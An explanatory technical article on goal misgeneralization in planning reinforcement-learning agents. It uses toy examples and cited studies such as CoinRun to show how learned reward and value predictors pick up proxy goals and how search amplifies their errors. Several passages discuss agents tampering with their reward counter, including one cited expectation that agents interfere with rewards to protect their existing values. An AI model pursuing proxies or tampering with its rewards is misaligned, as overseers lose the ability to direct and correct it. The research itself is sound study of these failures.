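# Goal Misgeneralization in the Learned Reward and Value Predictors Used by Planners

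## How planners use learned reward and value predictors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act from a number, called the reward, that follows each of its actions. The designers decide what earns reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it. Many agents learn a rule that maps each situation directly to an action. Others plan by scoring several possible courses of action before each move and starting on the one with the highest score. In many of these planning agents, the scores come from neural networks that have learned from experience to predict reward.

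Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, because the goal it learned merely coincided with the intended one during training. In a planner, the network that produces the scores is an obvious place where the wrong goal could be learned.

### One decision in a simple game

In an invented game, an agent earns one point for every apple it picks up. It stands at a fork in a corridor, with a single apple in a dead end one step to the left and a green door one step to the right. In the games played so far, the rooms behind green doors usually held several apples.

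A *policy* (or actor) maps the present situation to an action. After training on many such forks, it outputs "right" without comparing outcomes. A planner compares the predicted outcomes of each action. Its *dynamics model* predicts which state follows each action, here the dead end after "left" and the doorway after "right". Its *reward predictor* estimates the immediate reward of each step, 1 for left and 0 for right. Its *value function* (also called a critic or value network) estimates all the reward still to come, 0 from the dead end and 5 from the doorway. If the planner discounts later points by a factor of 0.9, left scores 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and right scores 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The planner also goes right, so an observer could not tell the two agents apart.

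Real planners look further ahead than one step. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the scoring rule of TD-MPC2, a leading planner for simulated robots:

$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^N Q(z_N, \pi(z_N))$$

A plan is a sequence of N actions, a₀ to a_{N−1}. The agent's compressed encoding of its current observation is z₀, and the dynamics model predicts each later z from the previous z and action. R is the reward predictor. Q is the value function, which here takes a state and an action, and the policy π supplies the action the agent would take when the plan ends. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

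The designers set γ and N. Training produces everything else in the formula, including the encoding. N is small, three steps in TD-MPC2, so a single number from Q has to stand for everything after the third step. No real reward appears anywhere in the sum. The plan that wins is the plan the predictors rate highest. (Here "predictor" covers R and Q together wherever the difference between them does not matter.)

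### How the predictors learn

The reward predictor R learns by ordinary curve fitting. The agent stores what it observed, what it did and what reward r followed, and training adjusts R until R(z, a) is close to r. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a variant used in Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that plays Minecraft. Its reward predictor learns from recorded play to predict the current reward and those of the next several steps.

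The value function is harder to train, because the total future reward is unknown at the moment of the decision. The usual remedy fits Q(s, a) to the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where s′ is the next state. One observed reward goes into this target, and the function's own estimate supplies the rest. In the apple game, the value of the fork comes partly from the estimated value of the doorway, and that in turn from the estimate for the room. If the doorway's estimate is too high, further training copies the excess back to the fork and then to whatever leads to the fork. Observed rewards correct the error only along paths that the agent really takes. The target also asks about the policy's action π(s′), even where a search chose the actions in the stored data. Chang and colleagues point out that the function must then give values for actions on which it had no training.

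Systems differ in how much of the value function's training target comes from observed rewards. The robot controller in *Cosmos Policy* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford, labels every step with the discounted final result after an episode ends, so its value function never learns from its own predictions. At the other extreme, Dreamer 4 trains its value function on imagined play, in which the reward predictor supplies the rewards. If that predictor has learned the wrong concept, the value function learns it too, and there are no real rewards at that stage to correct the error.

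### Two ways to search

Tree search suits games with a limited number of moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. MuZero searches with a dynamics model it has learned, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero uses the true rules. The search starts from the current position and grows a tree of imagined continuations, one branch at a time. At every node it follows the action whose estimated value plus a bonus is highest. The bonus grows with the probability that a policy network, the *policy prior*, assigns to the action, and shrinks as the search visits that action more often. When the search reaches a new position, the learned value function scores it, and the search uses the score to update the estimates on the path back to the root. After a fixed number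 of passes, MuZero samples its move, favouring the most-visited actions.

A robot arm has a continuous range of possible movements, so a tree cannot list them all. Planners for such machines use model predictive control instead. TD-MPC2 draws a batch of candidate action sequences, some at random and some from its policy, and scores each by the rule above. It draws the next batch near the best sequences from the last one, and repeats. Then it picks a high-scoring sequence, executes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. An older planner, PlaNet, works similarly but has no value function, so it adds up predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignores any that come later.

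### Goal misgeneralization in an agent and in a predictor

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure by the behaviour of the whole agent. It occurs when, in a new setting, the agent has the abilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour serves some other goal instead. They provisionally count an agent as having an ability if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

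In the running example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When a bot that took a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent still followed it from sphere to sphere, even though the agent could observe the negative rewards. When the agent's view was turned upside down, it got stuck. This is a failure of capability, which usually does less harm, because a motionless or random agent scores about zero, while the agent that competently followed the wrong bot scored far below zero.

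Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) propose a statistical test for goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, best known for its example of an agent that ran past the coin it should have collected. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, one that it optimizes some reward function and the other that it follows a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does. They say this requires both training varied enough to produce robust skills and a *proxy*, a feature or outcome that is correlated with reward in training but not later. They expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that occur more often.

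Later work keeps this core idea. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the failure in terms of a proxy goal that calls for behaviour similar to the intended goal's in training but different in deployment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames the problem as using an agent's training history to predict which goal it will pursue in unfamiliar surroundings.

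A predictor does not act, so the definition of goal misgeneralization needs adapting. A predictor misgeneralizes a goal if, in unfamiliar states, it consistently gives high scores to an identifiable outcome that accompanied reward in training, so that a planner maximizing the score would bring about that outcome. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a similar criterion. It describes a planner's reward model as containing goals if the model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, and it intends this account to cover planners that also use a value function.

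*My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) describes two ways a proxy can get into a value function. First, many value functions fit the same history of rewards. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying may produce identical histories. Second, the feature of a situation that caused an unexpected reward has to be inferred during training, and the inference can be wrong, much as a person on a date can mistake the first signs of flu for love.

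The definitions for agent and predictor can give different results for the same system, so behaviour alone does not show which component is at fault. A predictor may use a proxy for years without any visible effect if the search never reaches a plan for which the proxy and the reward differ. Conversely, an agent with a sound predictor may pursue the wrong thing because its dynamics model predicted apples where there were none.

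### Three faults behind a wrong score

Suppose the doorway in the apple game is truly worth 5 points. A predictor can misjudge such places for three different reasons.

*Estimation noise* is random scatter in the value function's estimates, such as 5.6 for one doorway and 4.5 for another just like it. More data reduces the scatter, and so does averaging over several networks.

A learned value function can produce *arbitrary output on unfamiliar inputs*. For example, an agent might reach a flooded corridor, unlike anything in its training, and its value function might return 40. A second network trained on the same data might return −3, because nothing in training determined the correct value. If the agent wades in, it is acting on an arbitrary estimate and not pursuing any particular goal.

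A *learned proxy* causes systematic errors. Suppose the apples were behind green doors in every training game, and the value function learned to assign high value to green doors. In a new level the apples are behind blue doors, but the value function still gives each green door a score of 5, so the agent goes skilfully from one empty green room to the next. A second network trained on the same games would probably make the same error, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agents' wrong goals recurred across training runs with different random seeds. Adding training games in which the apples are sometimes behind doors of other colours would help, but adding more games of the original kind would not.

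All three faults can make the predicted value higher than the return the agent then obtains. An overestimate therefore shows that something is wrong with the predictor, but not which fault is responsible. To show that the cause is a proxy, an experimenter has to find a feature that the errors correlate with, and then show that the planner pursues it.

Reward misspecification is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designer wanted the apples in a basket but rewarded the agent for picking them up. A predictor could learn that reward perfectly, and the agent would still not do what the designer wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction. Misspecification means that the training objective fails to capture what people want, while misgeneralization can occur even when the objective is perfect. A system can have both problems.

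Tampering with the reward channel, such as by editing the score counter, is harder to classify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts it as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Ngo and colleagues separate goals about the feedback mechanism from those caused by misspecified rewards or by chance correlations in the environment. They note that tampering can earn high reward under any reward function, so a definition of misspecification has to exclude it, or almost every reward function would count as misspecified. Much of the disagreement goes away if "tampering" refers to the act and "proxy" to one possible cause. A value function that learned "the counter goes up" instead of "the agent picks up apples" fits the training record equally well, and a planner that uses it may tamper once it finds a way. Tampering could also have other causes, and Byrnes expects some agents to interfere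 with their rewards to protect the values they already have.

### How a planner's errors might differ from a policy's

Policies can also misgeneralize, and most of the classic demonstrations involve policies. Writers on planners have proposed several reasons for treating learned predictors used in search as a separate case.

A planner chooses among many candidate plans by their predicted scores, unlike a policy, which outputs an action without scoring imagined outcomes. TD-MPC2 scores plans in batches and favours those with the highest scores, so one plan with an inflated score can determine what the robot does, even if the predictor scores the others accurately.

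The predictor also has to evaluate states that nobody has observed. Its inputs come from the dynamics model, and a planner that forms novel plans will compose situations that never occurred in training. Byrnes centres his argument on this problem in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that the planner evaluates plans with the learned value function, not the true reward, and that the two diverge on unfamiliar inputs, including any novel plan.

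Ngo and colleagues consider an agent with a learned dynamics model and a learned reward model. They argue that improving the dynamics model will probably help the agent make fewer mistakes in new situations, but can make goal misgeneralization worse if the reward model is systematically biased, because the agent then plans more effectively toward the wrong goal. For example, suppose the green doors in the apple game are behind a puzzle of levers. An agent with a poor dynamics model fails the puzzle, wanders about and picks up a few apples by accident, whereas an agent with a good one solves the puzzle every time and ends up in an empty room.

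The argument is sound as a conditional, but it depends on the reward model being "systematically biased". Random errors would not steer a better planner toward any one wrong goal. A more accurate dynamics model can also reduce the problem, because it predicts fewer impossible states, for which the reward model's output may be arbitrary. Ngo and colleagues report no experiment testing the argument. They use planners to build intuition in a paper that is mainly about agents without an explicit planner.

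The last proposed difference favours the planner, because its predictor is a separate part that engineers can inspect, test on chosen states or replace while keeping the dynamics model. They can also add a separate check. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planners that propose their own target states, some of them hallucinated, and describes a learned estimator that can reject the bad ones. Working out what a predictor has learned is harder. Ngo and colleagues choose PlaNet as their example because its goals should be easy to locate, but concede that it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

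Planners and policies overlap. Networks trained as plain policies can develop something like planning internally, as Ngo and colleagues note. Most planners use a policy to propose candidates, and many policies learn from a value function.

### Which current systems consult a predictor when they act

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of planning, using terms from the standard reinforcement learning textbook. In *decision-time planning*, the agent searches before each action. In *background planning*, the search or simulation happens during training, and the finished agent just runs its policy. Decision-time planning adapts immediately to a changed goal, but the model's errors enter the search again at every step. *World Models* (2026) and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) make the same distinction, and current systems include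 both kinds.

TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q, a planner introduced by Chang and colleagues in 2026, use their predictors at every step. Cosmos Policy can act with or without planning. Without planning, it outputs a short sequence of movements. With planning, it generates several candidate sequences, predicts the camera images that would follow each, and executes the one with the highest predicted value. Planning raised task completion by 12.5 percent on average in two difficult manipulation tasks with a real robot. Its developers found that human demonstrations alone could not train it to plan well, because they covered only successes and the value function was therefore trained on too narrow a range of situations. The developers had to add recordings of the robot's own attempts.

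Agents built on language models also use this design. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes WMA, in which a world model predicts the result of each candidate action, a value model scores the predictions, and the agent executes the best candidate while its policy stays frozen. *Seer* (2026) similarly compares research agents' candidate steps before any real tool runs, using one learned evaluator for several agents. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a model that predicts a machine-learning program's reward before the program runs, without predicting the resulting state. The paper also notes that picking the best of several outputs with a learned scorer is now a common use of extra computing power.

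Dreamer 4, by contrast, uses its reward predictor and value function to train a policy in imagined play, and the policy then acts without searching over plans. It obtains a diamond in Minecraft this way, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The Dreamer family grew out of PlaNet, which did search at every step (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). MR.Q, the method from which Chang and colleagues built MRS.Q, also acts through its policy without search. A proxy in the predictor can still affect these agents' behaviour, because their policies were trained to score highly on that predictor, but the agents do not search for new ways to score highly after training ends.

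Some robot planners search at every step without a reward predictor. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) and *RoboJEPA* (2026) describe systems in which the user supplies a picture of the desired result. RoboJEPA scores each candidate action sequence by how close its predicted outcome is to that picture in a learned space of image features. The user sets the goal, but the learned features still determine which outcomes count as close to it.

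## Why choosing the highest-scoring plan favours the predictor's errors

When a planner compares a hundred plans, some of the predicted scores are too high and some are too low. The plan with the highest score is more likely than the others to be overrated, even if the predictor is right on average about every plan. If the errors are random, the planner chooses a more or less arbitrary overrated plan, but if they come from a proxy, it repeatedly chooses the same kind of wrong plan.

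### From unbiased errors to an upward bias

Suppose two plans are equally good, and the predictor's score for each is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, independently of the other. Each score is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the higher score. That score is too low only when both scores are, which happens a quarter of the time. It is one point too high the other three quarters of the time, so its average error is ¾ − ¼ = +0.5 points.

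Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied it in management decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The two-plan case above follows one of their examples, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. They also found that when errors are normally distributed and the alternatives are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three alternatives and 1.54 with ten.

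The bias is largest when the alternatives are equally good. When their true values lie further apart, the best alternative is chosen more often and the bias shrinks, though more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures after the pair found an error in their simulation. For three alternatives spaced one standard deviation apart, the corrected average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22. At a spacing of two, it is 0.21, up from 0.05, even though the decision maker then picks the best alternative 92 percent of the time.

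The general proof takes two lines. Let J(a) be the predicted score of plan a, J\*(a) its true value, and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) the error. The planner chooses â, and the truly best plan is a\*. Because the planner chose â, J(â) is at least as large as J(a\*). Writing each score as true value plus error and rearranging gives

$$e(\hat a) - e(a^*) \;\ge\; J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \;\ge\; 0$$

The middle term is the regret, the value the planner loses by not choosing the best plan. If the errors average zero for every fixed plan, then e(a\*) also averages zero, because which plan is best does not depend on the errors. The planner then overestimates the value of its chosen plan, on average, by at least the regret. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to a driving planner that scores manoeuvres with learned reward and value predictors.

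The inequality holds whatever the errors are, so it covers proxies as well as noise. The errors include any from the dynamics model. The inequality depends only on the errors at two plans, the chosen one and the best one, so accuracy on all the others does not limit the loss. A better search does not remove the problem either. Qu and colleagues show that as their planner samples more and more candidates, the errors from the search disappear but the errors at those two plans remain.

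Larger errors cause disproportionately more bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with an owner deciding when to replace an engine. Taking the maximum inflates the value by 0.00001 when the errors have a spread of 0.05, and by 0.18, more than ten thousand times as much, when the spread is 0.5. Small errors almost never change whether keeping or replacing the engine looks better, but larger ones regularly do.

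### The same bias during training

*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) described this effect in a learning algorithm thirteen years before it was named the optimizer's curse. The paper analysed Q-learning, which trains a value function on the observed reward plus γ times the highest value that the function gives to any action in the next state. Because the training target includes this maximum, random errors in the value function push the target upward.

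They assumed independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the target is then too high by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. For five actions, ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.18. This is an upper limit. The excess falls to zero if the best action is so much better than the second-best that their error ranges do not overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the excess to be near the limit in navigation, where many movements are almost equally good, and nearer to zero in games with few good moves.

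Even an excess this small can do harm, because training copies it back from each state to the ones before it. For a task with a reward of 1 at a goal 60 steps away and five actions per step, they calculated that Q-learning should be expected to fail unless ε is below about 0.0094. In their simulated robot task, one of the less successful kinds of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, even though the final reward was only 1.

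Most of the planners in the previous section compute their training targets from the policy's action rather than from an explicit maximum. But training usually pushes the policy toward actions that the value function scores highly, so a milder version of the same bias can enter the targets. A planner may therefore start with inflated values and then select the most inflated of them.

### One familiar plan against many unfamiliar ones

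So far we have assumed that the predictor's errors are the same size for every plan. They usually differ, because the predictor is more accurate on plans that resemble its training data.

Suppose one familiar plan is truly worth 10, and the predictor's error on it has a spread of 0.5. The planner also considers several unfamiliar plans, each truly worth 8 with an error spread of 1.5. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero.

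On average, the highest-scoring of n unfamiliar plans has a score of 8 plus 1.5 times the average maximum of n standard normal draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, closely approximate that maximum as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.50 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

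| Unfamiliar plans considered | Average score of the best-looking one | How often the planner picks it | Average true value of the planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3 | about 60% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 11.8 | about 99% | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | almost always | 8.0 |

Without the unfamiliar plans, the planner would get 10. With a thousand of them to choose from, it picks one that is predicted to get 12.9 but actually gets 8. The predictor does not consistently favour any particular outcome, and if engineers retrained it with a different random seed, another of the thousand plans would score highest.

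A hundred candidates is a realistic number. Qu and colleagues' planner scores 135 candidate manoeuvres in each of two rounds, ten times a second. It then executes the first action of a weighted average of the top 16, which reduces the effect of any single score that is too high by chance. Real candidates are also less independent than those in the example. Many are nearly the same, and the predictor will tend to make similar errors on similar plans, so a thousand candidates may give far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a large error.

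Random error can also only make up for a limited difference in value between plans. Going from 10 plans to 1,000 raises the highest score by 2.6 points. If the familiar plan were worth 15, a planner comparing it with a thousand unfamiliar ones would still nearly always correctly choose it.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate toward its expected value before scoring, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose the planner's designers initially believe that plans of this sort are worth about 8, give or take 1. A score of 12.9 with a spread of 1.5 then shrinks to 9.5, while the familiar plan's 10 shrinks only to 9.6, so the familiar plan narrowly wins. Ben-Haim points out that the necessary probabilities are hard to obtain. The designers need to know how large the errors are on plans that nobody has tried.

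### How the bias changes with the depth of the search

*Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) works out how the bias depends on the depth of a tree search. They wanted to explain why adding search to trained Atari agents often lowered their scores, even though the search could simulate the game exactly.

Their search tries every possible sequence of d actions, with A actions available at each step, in a game without randomness. The game itself supplies the rewards along the way, and the trained value function scores the end of each sequence. The analysis rests on two assumptions:

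- The value function's errors are normally distributed and zero on average, and the derivation also treats them as independent. Their spread is σₒ if the sequence starts with the action that the original policy would take, and a larger σₑ if it starts with any other action, because training visited those states less often.
- The rewards and the true final values depend only on whether the first action was the policy's. All sequences that start with the policy's action are equally good, and so are all the others. Hallak and colleagues describe this as a worst case, since the rewards then give no help in finding the best action.

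There are A^(d−1) sequences that start with the policy's action and A^d − A^(d−1) that start with another. With more than two actions, the second group is larger as well as noisier. For a large number n of sequences with spread σ, the highest error is about σ(√(2 log n) − ½) on average, where log is the natural logarithm. Putting in the two group sizes and subtracting gives the gap between the biases:

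$$B_e - B_o \;\approx\; \sigma_e\Bigl(\sqrt{2d\log A} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigr) \;-\; \sigma_o\Bigl(\sqrt{2(d-1)\log A} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigr)$$

Bₒ is the average overestimate for the best-looking sequence that starts with the policy's action, and Bₑ is the same for sequences that start differently. The factors d and d − 1 appear because the logarithm of A^d is d log A. The approximation is accurate when A^(d−1) is much larger than 1. A sequence's score includes the value function's estimate discounted by γ^d, so overestimation gives the other actions an advantage of γ^d(Bₑ − Bₒ).

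With the spreads from the earlier example (0.5 and 1.5), ten actions, a depth of three and γ = 0.9, the gap is 3.56 and the discounted advantage is 2.6. The policy's action therefore has to be better by more than 2.6 points to score higher on average.

As the search goes deeper, the gap grows roughly with √d, but γ^d eventually falls faster than √d grows. A deeper search relies more on rewards that the game computes exactly and less on the value function's estimate. In this example the advantage is 2.7 at five steps, 2.3 at ten and 1.1 at twenty. If γ is 0.99, the advantage keeps growing until about fifty steps, and no exhaustive search over ten actions could reach that depth. In a real game deeper search can start to help much sooner because, contrary to the second assumption, the rewards along the way distinguish good sequences from bad ones.

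This benefit of depth depends on exact rewards and states. A planner that has to predict both adds new errors at every step, so looking further ahead can instead make its scores less reliable.

Hallak and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting the discounted gap from the score of every action except the policy's. They prove that, under their assumptions, the average scores then rank the policy's action and the best alternative correctly. They estimate the two spreads from the Bellman error, which is the difference between the value function's estimate for an action and the estimate from searching one step further. Their analysis concerns only noise, and the correction penalises an unfamiliar action only because its estimate is less consistent.

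### When all the predictors share a proxy

Averaging nine predictors with independent errors cuts the spread of the error to a third. In the example, the top score among the 1,000 unfamiliar plans is then about 9.6, and the planner picks that plan over the familiar one only about 6 percent of the time.

Now suppose that all nine predictors learned from games in which the apples were behind green doors. In the new level, one unfamiliar plan in 200 leads to a green door with an empty room behind it. Such a plan is truly worth 3, but each predictor gives it a score of about 14, because that is what green doors were worth in training. The error of predictor k on plan a has two parts:

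$$e_k(a) = b(a) + \varepsilon_k(a)$$

The term b(a) is the same for all the predictors. It is 11 for the green-door plans and zero for the rest. The term εₖ(a) is random and differs between predictors. Averaging nine predictors divides the variance of the random term by nine but leaves b(a) unchanged, so the green-door plan still scores 14. Averaging also makes the planner more likely to choose that plan, because ordinary plans no longer reach such a high score by luck.

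Searching more plans makes this error more likely. A search over 10 unfamiliar plans has a 5 percent chance of including at least one green-door plan. The chance rises to 39 percent for 100 plans and 99 percent for 1,000. Whenever the search includes one, the planner chooses it, worth 3, over the familiar plan worth 10. A green-door plan would probably win again after retraining with new random seeds, unlike the lucky winners in the noise example.

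The limit on a plan's length is another reason to expect plans that satisfy only the proxy to score highest. If picking up apples takes time, a plan that ignores them can pass more green doors than one that stops to collect them. A predictor that rewards green doors will then rate the plan that ignores apples higher. Ordinary play during training may never include such a plan, so the data would not have exposed the difference between the proxy and the intended goal.

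An error that is the same for every plan doesn't affect the planner's choice. If a predictor overrates all plans by 11 points, their order stays the same. Smith and Winkler similarly note that the optimizer's curse is smaller when the alternatives have errors in common, as when several ways of developing one oil field all rely on the same estimate of the oil in the ground. A proxy is harmful because its error is common to the predictors but differs between the plans.

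The same reasoning applies to planners that treat disagreement within an ensemble as a warning sign. Disagreement measures the random part of the error, so if all nine predictors score the green-door plan near 14, the planner gets no warning. It would get one if some of them had learned a different proxy, such as one based on the shape of the corridor. An ensemble therefore helps to the extent that its members have learned different things.

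In a more practical case, Qu and colleagues describe a planner that subtracts the predicted risk of a collision from each manoeuvre's score. In driving records, hard braking tends to occur when there is danger, so a risk predictor that only learns to match the records can learn that braking makes a collision more likely. A planner that used this predictor would tend to brake less. More records of the same kind would contain the same correlation. To correct the error, they copy each recorded manoeuvre with harder braking and penalize the predictor in training whenever it rates the copy as riskier. This requires no data on what would have happened if the driver had braked harder, but engineers must already know about the false association and the direction of the true effect.

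### Rewards for states that cannot occur

Selection also favours a third category of error, the arbitrary outputs that a predictor gives on unfamiliar inputs. Some inputs are unfamiliar because they are states that the real environment never produces. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studied what happens to a reward predictor when a flawed dynamics model generates such states.

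The example is a simple video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires bullets at three targets near the top. The agent loses 1 point for each shot, and gains 20 points for hitting the middle of a target or 10 for hitting it elsewhere. The explosion looks different for each kind of hit. The agent's dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of pixels around it. If the patch is too small to include a bullet under the target, the model predicts an explosion that never appears in the game.

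This picture never occurs in real play, so real play doesn't determine what reward the predictor should give it. A reward function could be perfectly accurate on every real screen and still give this picture any value. The most useful value for planning is probably 20, because this model produces the garbled explosion when the bullet has hit the middle. A different flawed model might produce the same picture for another reason, and then the right value would be different.

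Talvitie turned this into an error bound. The usual bound on a planner's value estimates adds two terms, the reward predictor's error on real states and a penalty for every wrong state that the dynamics model produces. The penalty treats each wrong state as the worst possible mistake. Talvitie's bound compares the rewards directly. The real environment and the model start in the same state and follow the same actions, so that after t steps the environment is in state s and the model is in state z. The average error in the estimated value of following such actions is then at most

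$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,R(s,a) - \hat R(z,a)\,\bigr|$$

Here R is the true reward, R̂ is the predicted reward, T is the number of steps, and 𝔼 denotes an average over the states and actions. If the model generates the wrong picture but the predictor gives it the right reward, the error is zero. Talvitie proves that this bound is never looser than the corresponding usual bound, in which the model also continues from its own generated states. The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness and that simulated actions are chosen without looking at the current state, for example uniformly at random.

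The bound suggests training the reward predictor on imagined states, each labelled with the real reward from the same step of the parallel run. In the Shooter experiments, the planner simulated 50 random continuations of 20 steps for each action and chose the action with the highest average return. With the undersized pixel patches, the planner failed when it used the game's true reward rule, which checks for the correct explosion pictures. It also did poorly with a predictor trained only on real screens. Planning with a predictor trained on imagined screens worked about as well as planning with a perfect dynamics model, provided that the learned dynamics model had also been trained on its own imagined states.

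The planner underestimated good shots and overlooked them, rather than pursuing garbled explosions, because the true rule gave no points for the distorted picture. Averaging over random continuations also gives a single inflated state less influence than a search for the best sequence would. A planner that searched for the best sequence could instead overestimate a plan if its predictor happened to give some impossible picture a high reward, since the search would favour actions predicted to lead to that picture.

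Training on imagined states also has a drawback, because it fits the reward predictor to the mistakes of one dynamics model. Engineers can then no longer replace the dynamics model and keep the reward predictor, which was one of the advantages of having separate parts.

### What accurate training leaves undecided

Low error in training does not guarantee good plans. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper about choosing decision rules from data, points out that optimization can systematically exploit a model's errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. It adds that existing methods mostly correct the estimate of how well the chosen rule will perform. Correcting that estimate does not improve the rule if the rule is poor.

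The green doors show why accuracy on average is a weak safeguard. If an empty room appeared behind a green door once in 10,000 training examples, an error of 11 points on that example would raise the average error by only about 0.001. But a planner that can find such a door at every decision will make the error at every decision, because it selects plans by their predicted score, regardless of how often similar cases appeared in training.

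This problem is worse for value functions because they learn partly from their own estimates. The engine example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* has four combinations of mileage and action, but the data don't include replacing the engine at high mileage. If the estimate for that missing combination is ten units too high, the other three values can match their training targets exactly and still be wrong by between 7.4 and 9.0 units, because the missing estimate feeds into those targets. The Bellman error is then zero on all the data, so a correction that relies on it, like that of Hallak and colleagues, could not detect the errors in these three values.

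*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about goals. The paper is about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas applies to any goal. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. The second goal diverges substantially from the first if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for the second is very bad for the first. The lemma states that a training method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside training if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, and the method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training.

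One example is a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system could learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

This lemma is about wrong goals, not noise. Its "may" gives no probability, and it relies on the strong assumption that training does not favour any optimal agent over another. Real training methods do favour some agents, and Langosco and colleagues expect them to lean toward simple or frequent proxies. More varied training data can also remove the ambiguity between two particular goals.

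The lemma covers agents' behaviour and does not address search or learned predictors. A reward predictor has to match the reward values in its data, which is a stricter requirement than producing the same best behaviour. Two goals that lead to the same actions but give different rewards would count as ambiguous under the lemma, but the predictor could still learn to distinguish them from its training data. If the rewards are also the same, as they are for apples and green doors in the original levels, the data cannot distinguish the two goals either.

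## Experiments comparing what a critic values with what its policy pursues

When the training data fits both the intended goal and a proxy, two networks trained on that data may learn different proxies. Many agents contain two such networks, a policy and a critic. In actor-critic training, the policy becomes more likely to take an action if the result is better than the critic estimated. After training, the policy acts without the critic, but experimenters can still show the critic any scene and compare its estimates with what the policy does. This comparison matters for planners because they rely on a network like the critic every time they act.

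### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their levels at random. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps using PPO, a standard actor-critic method. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

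Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and got to the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin on the way. They also worked out how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. The trained agent hit the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so it was not completely indifferent to coins.

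When the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. Less varied placement helped less in another of their games, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the training cheese was instead scattered over a region around the corner, the mouse kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because a mouse that heads for the corner is still rewarded when the cheese is nearby, whereas an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level gets no reward.

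### The critic favours the wall

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by running it on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

In training, the coin was within a step or two of the end wall, so a high value estimate there was correct. Without the coin, the correct estimate at the wall would be low. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall as a proxy for the coin.

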